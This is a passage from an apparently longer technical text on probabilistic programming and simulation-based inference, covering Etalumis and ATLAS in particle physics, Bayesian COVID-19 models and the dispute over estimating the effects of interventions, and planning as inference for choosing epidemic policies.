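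The number and kind of random choices vary between runs, so the network has a recurrent core that takes one step per choice. Each step receives the current address, the previous value and a summary of the calorimeter readings, and outputs a proposal distribution for the next value. When a new address turns up in training, the software adds layers for it, so the network grows with the number of distinct addresses in the data. In the Etalumis experiments, the network had about 157 million parameters after training on 3 million traces and 172 million after training on 15 million. One weakness is that the recurrent core has to carry everything relevant about earlier choices in its internal state. *Attention for Inference Compilation* (Harvey, 2019) adds an attention mechanism that gives each proposal direct access to any earlier value.

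During inference, Sherpa runs as usual, but the values it receives come from the network's proposals. Each run then gets the weight

W = p(Y | X) ∏ₜ f(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Y),

where f is the distribution in Sherpa's code for the choice xₜ, and q is the network's proposal for it. As with a hand-written proposal in Gen, a mediocre network normally only slows inference. For draws inside the rejection loops, f and q are the same and cancel. The simulator has to take part in every inference because, as *Probabilistic Surrogate Networks for Simulators with Unbounded Randomness* (2019) explains, the network can't work without the addresses that the program sends.

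### Training for rare decays

Some tau decays are about 10,000 times more probable than others, so a network trained on ordinary simulator runs would get very few examples of the rare ones. Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues therefore made all 38 decay channels equally probable during training, a technique they call prior inflation. The importance weights still use the original probabilities, which corrects for the change.

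Suppose that, before we see the data, a common channel is 10,000 times more probable than a rare one, and that a particular set of readings is ten times more probable under the rare channel. By Bayes' rule, the common channel is still 1,000 times more probable given those readings. A network trained on equal numbers of both would propose the rare channel ten times out of eleven. But each run with the common channel gets 10,000 times the weight of a run with the rare one, which restores the correct odds. This is inefficient, because only about one run in eleven affects the result much.

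In one test, the true decay was a very rare one into three charged kaons and a neutrino, which leaves a pattern in the calorimeter similar to that of a much more common decay into a single pion. The network proposed the rare decay most often. After weighting, the common decay became the most probable, with a small probability left on the true one, and a long Markov chain run gave the same result. The inference was correct even though the posterior favoured the wrong decay, because the common decay was more probable given those readings and Sherpa's probabilities.

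### The supercomputer experiment

Baydin, Shao and colleagues trained their largest network on 15 million traces, which occupied 1.7 terabytes and took three hours to generate on 32 nodes of Edison, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran the training on up to 1,024 nodes of Edison and of Cori, a newer supercomputer at the same laboratory. On Cori, with 32,768 processor cores, training processed an average of 28,000 traces per second, about half of what perfect scaling from a single node would have given. One difficulty was that traces with different sequences of addresses need different arrangements of the network, so they can't be processed together. Sorting the traces so that most of those in each batch had the same sequence made training up to 50 times faster.

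As a reference, they ran two Markov chain Monte Carlo chains on the same simulator and used R̂ to check that both chains had reached the same distribution. In the companion paper, one chain started from the true decay and the other from a random one. This is a stronger test than two random starts because it can reveal whether the randomly started chain has missed the region around the truth, but it is only possible with simulated data, where the true decay is known. The chains needed about a million steps to converge, then about 100,000 steps for each new independent draw.

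The two methods agreed closely on the tau's momentum, its decay channel, the energies of the two most energetic decay products, and the energy that seemed to be missing. The Markov chain took 115 hours to produce 7.68 million traces. Inference compilation produced 2 million in 30 minutes, which Baydin, Shao and colleagues describe as a 230-fold speed-up.

That figure compares elapsed times on different amounts of hardware. The Markov chain ran on one node, and inference compilation ran on 24 nodes of a newer type. The Markov chain used 115 node-hours and inference compilation used 12, about a tenth as many. Inference compilation also benefits from using many nodes at once, whereas a Markov chain has to take its steps in order, but this shortens the elapsed time without reducing the amount of computation.

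The speed-up also excludes training. In the companion paper, training took two days on 32 nodes, or 1,536 node-hours, and each inference then took under half an hour on 20 nodes of the same type as the Markov chain's. Each observation therefore saved at least 105 node-hours, so the savings made up for training after about 15 observations, assuming that the training nodes were comparable. For an experiment with millions of similar collisions, training would be a negligible share of the computation. But inference would take up to ten node-hours per collision, which is far too much to analyse them all, so the method in this form suits a small number of especially interesting events.

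The agreement with the Markov chain is good evidence that the inference was roughly correct, but the chain was not a very precise reference. At 100,000 steps per independent draw, its 7.68 million steps gave only about 70 independent draws after the first million steps were discarded. This is enough to compare the overall shapes of distributions. However, an estimated probability near one half would still have a standard error of about six percentage points, and the draws would provide very little information about an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand.

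The simulator generated all the observations in these experiments. The experiments therefore tested whether the software could invert Sherpa and the simplified calorimeter, not whether either program matches a real detector. They used single tau decays, which are much simpler than complete collisions. The search for physics beyond the Standard Model in the companion paper's title was a long-term aim, and the paper's tests used only ordinary decays. Physicists would need a simulator that includes a new particle before they could look for it this way. Both papers leave a full LHC analysis to future work.

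The performance figures are from 2019, when the system ran on PyTorch 1.0 and used CPUs rather than the GPUs now used for most neural-network training. The method of controlling a simulator through its random numbers doesn't depend on that hardware and isn't limited to physics. Researchers have also applied it to malaria simulators.

### Learning from the simulator's outputs alone

Physicists at the LHC have published measurements made with a different approach, neural simulation-based inference. It also trains networks on simulated data, but it does not intervene while the simulator runs. It needs only the simulator's outputs and the settings that produced them, so physicists can use it with a full detector simulation without modifying any code. However, it does not infer the history of an individual collision. Physicists instead use it to estimate a few quantities in the theory from many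 collisions.

The version used at ATLAS, one of the LHC's large experiments, relies on a property of classifiers. Suppose a network learns to tell events simulated under hypothesis 1 from an equal number simulated under hypothesis 0. With unlimited data, its best possible output for an event x is

s(x) = p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)), and therefore p₁(x) / p₀(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

An output of 0.8 means that the event is four times as probable under hypothesis 1 as under the other hypothesis. Multiplying these ratios across all events shows how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other, even though nobody can write down either probability. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe described this use of classifiers in a 2015 paper, which *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem* (2026) cites alongside the ATLAS work. Cranmer and Louppe later worked on Etalumis.

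*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) developed the method for "off-shell" Higgs bosons, whose mass in a given event is far above the usual value. The method estimates the signal strength μ, which is 1 if the Standard Model's prediction is right and 0 if the process doesn't occur. The Higgs process can produce the same four outgoing particles as a background process, and quantum interference between the two makes the number and pattern of events depend on both μ and √μ. Traditional analyses count events in a histogram of one variable, but with interference no single variable captures all the relevant information for every value of μ.

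Interference doesn't require a new network for every μ. Let S stand for the Higgs process alone, B for the background alone, and T for both together at μ = 1. If n is the expected number of events, then

p(x | μ) / p_S(x) = [(μ − √μ) n_S + √μ n_T p_T(x)/p_S(x) + (1 − √μ) n_B p_B(x)/p_S(x)] / n(μ).

At μ = 0 only the background term remains, and at μ = 1 only the term for both processes remains. The theory gives the dependence on μ, so classifiers only need to estimate two ratios, p_T/p_S and p_B/p_S. ATLAS averaged an ensemble of 500 networks to make the estimates more stable, and training took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

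In the ATLAS method, the network's output is itself the estimate of the likelihood ratio, so an error by the network can bias the result. In Etalumis, by contrast, inference compilation corrects the network's proposals using the probabilities in the simulator's code. The ATLAS Collaboration also contrasts its method with histogram analyses, where a poorly trained classifier makes the measurement less sensitive but doesn't make it wrong.

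ATLAS therefore tests the networks extensively. One test multiplies the weight of each simulated event from one process by the estimated ratio, which should make the sample match the other process. ATLAS then trains a separate classifier to distinguish the reweighted events from events simulated for the other process. If the classifier can tell them apart, the ratio is wrong somewhere. To set confidence intervals, ATLAS also simulates thousands of complete experiments at known values of μ and measures how the result varies. This can compensate for some remaining errors in the networks, but it assumes that the simulation is accurate. ATLAS represents known uncertainties in the simulation as additional parameters and trains more classifiers to learn their effects. The demonstration in the method paper had two such parameters, whereas a full analysis typically has 100 to 200.

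ATLAS has since applied the method to real collisions, in a 2025 measurement of off-shell Higgs bosons decaying to four leptons. The expected significance, which is the strength of evidence that the experiment should typically find if the Standard Model is right, was 1.3 standard deviations, up from 0.5 in an earlier analysis of the same data. The observed significance was 2.5, well short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. The expected values are a better measure of the improvement, because the observed value also depends on luck.

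Most applications so far have estimated couplings, the strengths of interactions between particles, for which theory gives a simple formula like the one above. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (Bahl and Das, 2026) instead estimates the masses and widths of hypothetical new particles. Changing a mass shifts and distorts the whole signal, so a network trained in a single round would need simulations across the full range of possible values. Bahl and Das train in several rounds, focusing each new batch of simulations on values that are more probable given the observed data. In tests that included one case with an exactly known likelihood, this gave more accurate and better calibrated results than a single round with the same number of simulated events. The later rounds are specific to one set of observations, so some of the training has to be repeated for new data. This would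 be a serious drawback for analysing collisions one at a time, as Etalumis does, but it matters much less for a measurement that combines years of collisions into a single result.

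## Estimating the course of an epidemic

Particle physicists had decades to build Sherpa before anyone attached inference software to it, but epidemiologists facing COVID-19 in early 2020 had to write their models within weeks. They wanted to know how many people were catching the virus each day. Nobody could count these infections because most countries only had enough tests for severely ill and high-risk people. Deaths were recorded more reliably, though they lagged infections by about three weeks. A probabilistic program can infer the earlier infections from the recorded deaths.

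### A model small enough to work by hand

The central quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. (It has nothing to do with the convergence statistic R̂.) Infections grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The renewal equation gives the number of new infections I on day t:

Iₜ = Rₜ (g₁Iₜ₋₁ + g₂Iₜ₋₂ + g₃Iₜ₋₃ + …)

Here gₛ is the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after that person was infected. The term in brackets is the number of people infected recently, weighted by how infectious they are today, so R is the number of newly infected people divided by the number of people infecting them.

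Suppose that 0.2 of transmissions happen one day after the infecting person caught the virus, 0.5 after two days and 0.3 after three. One infection in 100 is fatal, and death occurs three, four or five days after infection with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These delays are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic manageable. Restrictions begin on day 6.

```
seed     = sample(Exponential(mean=1000))   # daily infections, days 1 to 3
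R_before = sample(PositiveNormal(3, 1))     # R without restrictions
effect   = sample(Gamma(1, 1))              # strength of the restrictions
infections[1..3] = seed                     # none before day 1
for t in 4..10:
    R = R_before * exp(-effect * restricted[t])
    infections[t] = R * sum(g[s] * infections[t-s] for s in 1..3)
    expected = 0.01 * sum(d[s] * infections[t-s] for s in 3..5)
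    observe(NegativeBinomial(expected, 5), deaths[t])
```

The table shows one run, in which the program draws 1,000 infections a day for the first three days, an initial R of 2, and an effect of 1.39, which divides R by four.

| Day | R | Infectors | New infections | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 890 | 10.0 |
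| 7 | 0.5 | 1,978 | 989 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1,363 | 681 | 18.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 898 | 449 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 727 | 364 | 12.9 |

On day 6, the people infected on days 5, 4 and 3 count as 0.2 × 2,400 + 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,780 infectors, and with R at 0.5 they infect 890 others. The infections of days 6, 5 and 4 lead to 0.01 × (0.25 × 890 + 0.5 × 2,400 + 0.25 × 2,000) = 19.2 expected deaths on day 9. New infections fall by more than half as soon as the restrictions begin, but expected deaths keep rising for another three days.

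Every column after the first is latent. The program observes only the reported deaths, which vary around the expected number, and it takes the date of the restrictions as given. Because reporting is irregular, the program uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation than independent deaths would produce. On day 9 the distribution's standard deviation is about 10, so a report of 12 or 27 deaths would be unremarkable.

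The fatality rate can't be estimated from deaths alone, however long the series, because half as many infections, each twice as likely to be fatal, would produce the same expected deaths every day. It has to come from other studies, as does the time between infections. If infections double every three days and each person infects others exactly 6.5 days after catching the virus, R is 2^(6.5/3), or about 4.5. With a gap of 5 days, the same growth gives an R of about 3.2.

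### Deaths in 11 European countries

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, fitted a larger model of this kind to deaths up to 4 May 2020, around when Italy and Spain relaxed their lockdowns. The team, mainly at Imperial College London, wrote it in Stan. A technical description of an earlier version, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), gives average delays of 6.5 days from one infection to the next and about 23 days from infection to death. The model multiplies new infections by the share of the population that has not yet had the virus.

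The interventions were encouraging social distancing, telling ill people to isolate, closing schools, banning public events, and lockdown. An extra term marked the first intervention of any kind. For country m, the reproduction number was

Rₜ,ₘ = R₀,ₘ exp(−Σ αₖ − βₘ),

where the sum covers the interventions in force on day t, and βₘ applies only once the country's last intervention has begun. R can therefore change only on the day of an intervention, and changes at once. If people became more cautious a week before a lockdown, the model has no way to represent it.

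Each country has its own initial R, but the effects αₖ are the same everywhere, so countries with older epidemics inform the estimates for countries with newer ones. The adjustment βₘ lets the last intervention, usually lockdown, be stronger in one country than in another. The model draws these adjustments from a normal distribution centred on zero and infers its width from the data. If the countries look alike, the width shrinks and their estimates move towards a common value, which statisticians call partial pooling.

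Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R had fallen from about 3.8 on average to 0.66, a drop of 82 per cent, and that it was below 1 in all 11 countries. They attributed an 81 per cent reduction in R to lockdown (95 per cent interval 75 to 87). They also estimated that between 3.2 and 4.0 per cent of the population had caught the virus. A large antibody survey in Spain closely matched the model's figure for that country. This is valuable evidence because antibody surveys measure infections directly, without the assumed fatality rate needed to estimate infections from deaths.

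The most famous result was that the interventions had averted 3.1 million deaths, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million. To get this figure, the team simulated an epidemic in which R stayed at its initial level and subtracted the deaths in the fitted model. With an R of 3.8, the virus would eventually infect almost everyone. The model implies that about 1 per cent of infections were fatal, and 1 per cent of the 375 million inhabitants is 3.75 million. The estimate of deaths averted is therefore close to the population multiplied by the fatality rate, and it depends very little on how much of the fall in R the model attributes to each intervention.

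Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario without interventions "illustrative only". People would have changed their behaviour without government orders, which makes the estimate of deaths too high, while overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality rate, which makes it too low. Some who used the figure dropped this caveat. According to *The coronavirus response*, an article on the reception of pandemic models, the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, about 1 per cent of the country's population.

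### Interventions introduced close together

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. When data are finite and noisy, there is also the question of practical identifiability. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, following Melikechi and colleagues, describes this as the ability to "discern different parameter values based on noisy observations".

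Suppose that in the small model above, schools closed on the day the lockdown began. The deaths show that R fell from 2 to 0.5, so the two effects must add up to 1.39. The expected deaths are the same whether the whole effect is assigned to the lockdown, the whole effect to school closures, or half to each. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the total more precise but could not show how to divide it between the two.

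The software will still report a posterior for the split, which can be correct, but it comes entirely from the prior. If both effects have a Gamma(1, 1) prior, every split is equally likely, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one effect accounts for over nine tenths of the total. With a Gamma(1/6, 1) prior, the chance is 72 per cent. A convergence diagnostic would find no problem in either case, because the computation is correct.

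Flaxman and colleagues used the second kind of prior, with a small shift that allowed interventions to increase transmission. They chose it to spread the combined effect of all six terms evenly between almost complete suppression and a slight increase. As a side effect, it favours explanations in which one intervention accounts for nearly all of the effect. In *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) calculate that for a realistic total effect, the prior density is 64.3 if one intervention dominates and 0.0023 if all six contribute equally. The prior doesn't favour any particular intervention, so the timing of deaths has to determine which one dominates.

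The timing of the interventions provided little information, because all the countries introduced them within 22 days, mostly within a single week, and several had very few infections at the time. Gustafsson and colleagues, a group of Swedish engineers that includes Kristian Soltesz, rewrote the model as a linear regression and calculated the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate could have. In units of the noise variance, this minimum ranged from 0.010 to 0.039 for the five individual effects but was only 0.0015 for their sum. Researchers could therefore estimate the total fall in R much more precisely than each intervention's share of it. If the paper reports the results in the order it lists the interventions, the smallest individual figure is for lockdown. That would give Flaxman and colleagues some support, though lockdown's effect would still be much less certain than the total.

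Sweden, the most awkward case for the lockdown estimate, was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and deaths fell there too. When the Swedish group ran the published code, the ban on public events reduced R by 71 per cent in Sweden but by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. The country-specific term βₘ made this possible, because the ban was Sweden's last intervention. If the modeller counts a different crowd limit as a ban, or counts the closure of secondary schools and universities as a school closure, a different intervention comes last and the model attributes the effect to that one instead. It would be a strange coincidence if a ban on events was enough only in the one country that avoided lockdown. A simpler explanation is that the model assigns most of the decline to whichever intervention came last.

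*Nature* published this objection from Soltesz and his colleagues later in 2020, together with a reply from the Imperial team. Both sides accepted that the data could not separate the effects of the interventions other than lockdown, as the original paper had already stated, but they disagreed about lockdown. The original paper reports that lockdown's effect remained large in every country when each country had its own independent lockdown effect, and it also tests the results by leaving out one country at a time. These checks make it unlikely that a single unusual country produced the estimate, but they don't address the possibility that the effect attributed to lockdown came from other measures, or from voluntary changes in behaviour, a few days earlier in the same country.

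In a commentary on the paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) raised the different objection that R falls automatically as fewer people remain to be infected. The model already includes this effect. If only 4 per cent of the population had caught the virus, the effect would have reduced R by about 4 per cent, far less than the 82 per cent fall that needed explaining.

### Later estimates

One way to test the model is to remove the assumption that R changes only on intervention days. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, kept the renewal equation but let R follow a smooth curve. Fitted to UK deaths, this version estimated that infections began to fall before the full lockdown of 24 March 2020. A separate method that assumed no epidemic model gave the same result for the UK, and its estimates had fatal infections in Sweden beginning to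 fall only a day or two later.

Wood's result shows that the original conclusion about the UK depended on its assumptions about R, but the smooth curve Wood used may introduce a bias. It can't represent a sudden drop and may spread it over the days before and after, making the decline appear to start too early. Wood examines this possible bias. The result also depends on the delay from infection to death, because an error of a few days would move the peak to the other side of the lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues used an estimate of the time from symptoms to death based on 24 patients in Wuhan. Wood combined it with two other studies, for a total of 99 patients, and carried the remaining uncertainty through the analysis.

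Researchers can also compare countries that chose different policies. A study quoted in the statistics blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) used Sweden and South Korea as comparisons for eight countries with mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures. Case growth slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries after they introduced interventions, but the study found no clear additional benefit from the stricter ones. This doesn't show that the benefit was zero. The comparison assumes that Sweden and South Korea resembled the other countries in everything else that affects case growth, and case counts also changed with the availability of tests.

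More varied data can help separate the effects. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, studied 41 countries, which introduced different sets of measures in different orders. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* also extends the Imperial approach to more countries. It notes that both studies estimated the delay from infection to a confirmed case from data, whereas the earlier model assumed a delay. It warns that analysts still have a lot of freedom in preparing the data and choosing priors.

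*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) measured how much analysts' decisions affect the results by rerunning the Imperial model and several variations of a newer one. The Imperial results changed considerably, and the newer model was somewhat more robust. The paper also proves that these models estimate an intervention's average additional effect when combined with the other policies in the data, not its effect alone. An estimate for lockdown is therefore the effect of adding lockdown to the policies governments usually already had in place.

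### What writing the model in Stan contributed

The dispute moved quickly because the assumptions were in a program that anyone could run. Critics could change the date of a Swedish ban, or remove the country-specific term, and see how the estimates changed. It would have taken much longer to find which assumption the estimates depended on from a verbal argument about lockdowns, or from code that mixed the model with its inference algorithm.

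The Imperial team also revised its model quickly. Between its first report in March and the paper published in June, the team added the depletion of susceptible people, replaced the prior on the interventions, and moved the country-specific term from lockdown to the last intervention. None of these changes required a new inference algorithm. But each revision also gives modellers a chance to settle on the version with the most convincing fit. The critics argued that moving the country-specific term hid a problem with Sweden that would have been obvious in the earlier plots.

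Some analyses remained impractical even with Stan. Wood reports that models like these typically take hours to fit in general Bayesian software, and that allowing for uncertainty in the delay before death would multiply the computing time by 10 to 100. He wrote a faster approximate method instead.

Stan also provided an interval for every estimate, but those intervals are valid only if the model is right. The range of 75 to 87 per cent for lockdown does not account for the possibility that R changed between interventions. Stan also could not supply the information missing from the death counts. That would have had to come from countries that introduced the interventions in different orders or from random testing of the population.

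### Weekly estimates of R

Public-health agencies usually need to know whether infections are rising, which is an easier question than why. The Imperial team turned to this easier question in its later work on some 400 local areas of the UK. Mishra explains in *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al* that the model left out interventions because collecting and checking data on them for every area would have made near-daily updates almost impossible. Instead, the model had the reproduction number, R, follow a random walk from week to week. The group also released its methods as a package for the R programming language, which *Epidemia* (2021) describes.

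A similar package, EpiNow2, runs its model in Stan and lets R vary smoothly over time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it from 2022 to 2026 to estimate R in each state from emergency-department visits. An archived edition of CDC's *Behind the Model* explains why this works even though most infected people never go to hospital. If one infection in 50 leads to a visit, the counts of newly infected people and of the people who infected them are both 50 times too low, and the error cancels when one is divided by the other. If that fraction changes suddenly, for instance because a variant causes more severe illness, the estimate is biased until the fraction settles.

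CDC also tested EpiNow2 on simulated epidemics with a known R. The simulations used a different model from the one used for inference, so the test was broader than simulation-based calibration, though it still depends on the simulated epidemics being realistic. In fewer than 10 of the thousands of runs in the 2023–24 season, CDC changed a prior to help the sampler converge.

Other organisations reused these results. *CDC Epidemic Trends and Rt snapshots for AZ, CO, NM, and UT* (2026), from the US disease-modelling group ACCIDDA, used data reported up to 21 April 2026. It listed COVID-19 as "likely growing" in Colorado and declining in New Mexico and Utah. CDC uses "likely growing" when the probability that R exceeds 1 is between 75 and 90 per cent, and "growing" when it is above 90 per cent.

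By June 2026, CDC had replaced EpiNow2. The current edition of CDC's *Behind the Model* describes its replacement, a generalised additive model, which is a form of regression that fits smooth curves. The model first estimates the trend in visits, then converts it into R with the renewal equation. CDC had fitted EpiNow2 to each state separately, and fitting it to hundreds of smaller areas in the same way would have taken too much computing time. The new model is fitted to local areas jointly and shares information among them, giving more weight to areas connected by commuting. This makes its estimates more stable where visits are few. In the 2024–25 season, it predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as EpiNow2.

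## Choosing epidemic interventions by inference

Inference can also help to choose a policy. Instead of conditioning an epidemic model on recorded deaths, a planner conditions it on an outcome that people want, such as infections staying below hospital capacity. The software then infers which policies tend to go with that outcome. Researchers call this planning as inference, and Wood, Warrington and colleagues (2021), in *Planning as Inference in Epidemiological Dynamics Models*, applied it to COVID-19 and influenza. (This is Frank Wood, who also worked on inference compilation, and not the Wood who fitted a smooth curve to UK deaths.)

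### Conditioning on a goal

The method separates the settings that a government can control, θ, from the facts that it can't, η. The date on which schools close belongs to θ, and the incubation period belongs to η. Both are latent variables with priors. For each day t, the modeller adds a variable Yₜ, which is 1 if the situation that day is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The software then computes

p(θ | Yₜ = 1 for every t).

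Rejection sampling, the simplest method, keeps a policy only if every day of the simulated epidemic was acceptable. The prior on θ is usually uniform because it describes the range of policies worth considering.

The full procedure also conditions on data from the outbreak so far, and ends with someone choosing among the remaining policies by cost. Wood and colleagues left out both steps. They took the disease's properties from published estimates and describe their method as a way to screen policies for people to consider further.

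### A model with six compartments

The first model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious with a mild, severe or critical infection, or recovered. Differential equations determine how quickly people move between these compartments. The model's only control reduces transmission by a fixed fraction u, which lowers the initial reproduction number from R₀ to (1 − u)R₀.

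The United States has 0.0029 hospital beds per person, and roughly one in five COVID-19 cases needed a bed. Wood and colleagues therefore required that no more than 1.45 per cent of the population (0.0029/0.2) be infectious at any time.

They first fixed every property of the disease at its best estimate. This left the model with no randomness, so a policy either worked or didn't. The weakest policy that worked cut transmission by 37.5 per cent. They then drew the incubation period, the infectiousness and other properties from their published ranges and tried the same policy again. It failed in about half of the simulated epidemics, because a policy that only just works for a typical epidemic will fail for most that are worse than typical. Staying below the limit with 90 per cent probability required cutting transmission by half.

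They also simulated a government that revises its policy as the epidemic develops. Starting on day 200, with the virus already spreading, the software found the weakest control that met the 90 per cent standard, simulated the next stage of the epidemic, and repeated the calculation from the new state. The control had to be strong at first but could be weaker later, as more people became immune.

A government can't set u directly. It can close workplaces or recommend masks, but someone has to estimate how much each measure reduces transmission. Such estimates are hard to make, as the disputed ones for lockdowns show.

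### A model of every resident

Agent-based models describe policies in more concrete terms because they simulate individual people. FRED, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, assigns every resident of a region to a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace, then simulates their contacts hour by hour. Its synthetic populations are based on US census data.

Wood and colleagues connected FRED to pyprob through PPX, the protocol that Etalumis used for Sherpa. Pyprob selected the policy settings and checked the constraint each day, but FRED still drew its other random numbers itself. This is enough for rejection sampling, but not for pyprob's Markov chain methods, which need control of the individual random choices.

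The first study simulated influenza in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for up to 150 days. The goal was to keep the infected share of the population below 10 per cent at all times. The five controls were the length of a shelter-in-place order, the share of people who complied, the share of people with symptoms who isolated, the infection level at which schools closed for three weeks, and the share of people who washed their hands regularly. Each control had a uniform prior. Of one million simulated outbreaks, 40 per cent met the goal.

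In most successful runs, the hand-washing rate was above 50 per cent and schools closed before 7 per cent of the population had been infected. If only 70 per cent of people washed their hands regularly, the isolation rate had to be high, but a lower rate was enough with more hand washing. A method that returned only the best policy would not show this trade-off.

Wood and colleagues used these results to draw up an example of a mild policy. Under it, schools close when 2 per cent of people have been infected, the targets are 80 per cent for hand washing and 50 per cent for isolation, and no one is ordered to shelter in place. In the one simulated outbreak they show, this policy reduced the peak from 215,799 infected households on day 29 to 65,997 on day 83, after schools had reopened. A single run can't establish how often the policy works. The finding about sheltering may also be partly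 due to the prior, which only allowed orders of up to 14 days.

The second study simulated COVID-19 among the 3.4 million people of the Seattle area, with limits on daily hospital admissions and deaths. The controls were social distancing, workplace closures and school closures. Social distancing mattered most, and Wood and colleagues concluded that more than 70 per cent of people should practise it. They repeated the analysis for three starting dates. For the last date, June 2021, slightly looser controls were enough to meet much tighter limits because 47 per cent of the population had been vaccinated.

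Wood and colleagues calibrated the models only crudely and did not account for economic or cultural harms. They explicitly reject the inference that milder measures could have controlled COVID-19, and claim only that existing models and software can do this kind of calculation. They add that in simple cases, trying a range of settings by hand would do the same job.

They also warn against considering very detailed policies. If a policy closes one park and leaves a nearby one open, people may crowd into the open one, and a model that omits this response will make the policy look better than it is. The more detailed policies the software can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that succeeds only because of a flaw in the model. They advise considering only policies that the model is likely to represent reasonably well.

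### When conditioning on success misleads

Even if the model is right, a run can meet the goal because the policy was good or because the epidemic was easy to control. Conditioning on success makes both good policies and easily controlled epidemics more probable. Suppose a virus has a 70 per cent chance of being mild and a 30 per cent chance of being severe, and a planner gives equal prior probability to a light policy and a strict one.

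| Policy | Success if mild | Success if severe | Overall success | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 0% | 70% | 42% |
| Strict | 100% | 90% | 97% | 58% |

With 1,000 runs of each policy, the light one succeeds 700 times and the strict one 970 times, so the posterior ranks them correctly. This always holds when the policy is fixed, the prior is uniform and the goal is yes-or-no, because Bayes' rule then makes the posterior proportional to the probability of success.

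But the light policy has a 42 per cent share of the posterior even though it overwhelms the hospitals three times in ten, so a planner would be badly wrong to treat every policy in the posterior as safe. The successful runs also make the virus look milder than it is. It is mild in 1,400 of the 1,670, or 84 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the virus. The virus is mild in every successful run of the light policy, so those runs can't be used to forecast what will happen under that policy.

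The posterior also adds up to 1 however poor the options are. If the light policy worked 0.7 per cent of the time and the strict one 0.97 per cent, their shares would still be 42 and 58 per cent. A low fraction of successful runs would reveal the problem, but a plot of the posterior doesn't show that fraction, even though the software records it. With a uniform prior, a policy's probability of success is that fraction multiplied by the ratio of the policy's posterior density to its prior density. In the influenza study the fraction was 0.4, so a combination of controls that always worked would have a posterior density 2.5 times its prior density. A plot of one control at a time shows only the success rate when the other four controls are set at random.

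The ranking can be wrong if the policy in the model depends on the epidemic. Suppose the modelled government chooses the light policy in 80 per cent of mild epidemics and 20 per cent of severe ones. In 1,000 runs, the light policy now succeeds 560 times and the strict one 356 times, so the light policy has 61 per cent of the posterior probability. The light policy is no more effective than before, but it looks better because the government mostly uses it when the virus is mild. Wood and colleagues warn about this reversal of cause and effect, and they avoid it by making θ independent of η in the prior and by not letting modelled policies react to the outbreak.

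### Goals with a score

Planning as inference has a more serious problem when goals are scored numerically. The standard version, which Levine describes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), weights each run by the exponential of its total reward. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from conditioning on a yes-or-no event, which is the method Wood and colleagues use.

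Suppose the reward is minus the number of deaths in thousands. Policy A always leads to 2,000 deaths. Policy B leads to none with probability 0.3 and to 10,000 with probability 0.7, so it causes 7,000 deaths on average. The average weight is e⁻², or 0.135, for A and 0.3 + 0.7e⁻¹⁰, or 0.300, for B. Inference therefore gives B more than twice the weight of A, although B causes three and a half times as many deaths on average.

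In a plan with several steps, the same thing happens at each step. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the value of the next state, exact inference gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The exponential lets one very good outcome dominate the average, even if much worse outcomes are more likely. Levine attributes this to a false assumption that the planner has some control over chance events as well as its own actions. He corrects it by holding the probabilities of those events fixed and letting inference change only the choice of actions. The last term then becomes the ordinary average, E[V(s′)]. In the example, A has a value of −2 and B has a value of −7, so the odds of choosing A over B are e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

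Later work treats the problem similarly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes a 2024 correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which adds an entropy term so that inference maximises the expected reward.

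### Asking how probable success is

Wood and colleagues offer a different remedy for yes-or-no goals. Their nested formulation conditions on the policy having a high enough probability of success:

p(θ | p(Yₜ = 1 for every t | θ) > p₀).

The software draws a policy, simulates many epidemics under it, and keeps the policy only if it succeeds in at least a fraction p₀ of them. With p₀ at 0.95, the light policy fails the test and the strict one passes. If no policy is good enough, the software keeps none, which is more useful to a planner than a ranking of bad options. The test depends on a policy's average performance over all possible epidemics, so passing it is not evidence that the virus is mild, and the planner's beliefs about the virus don't change.

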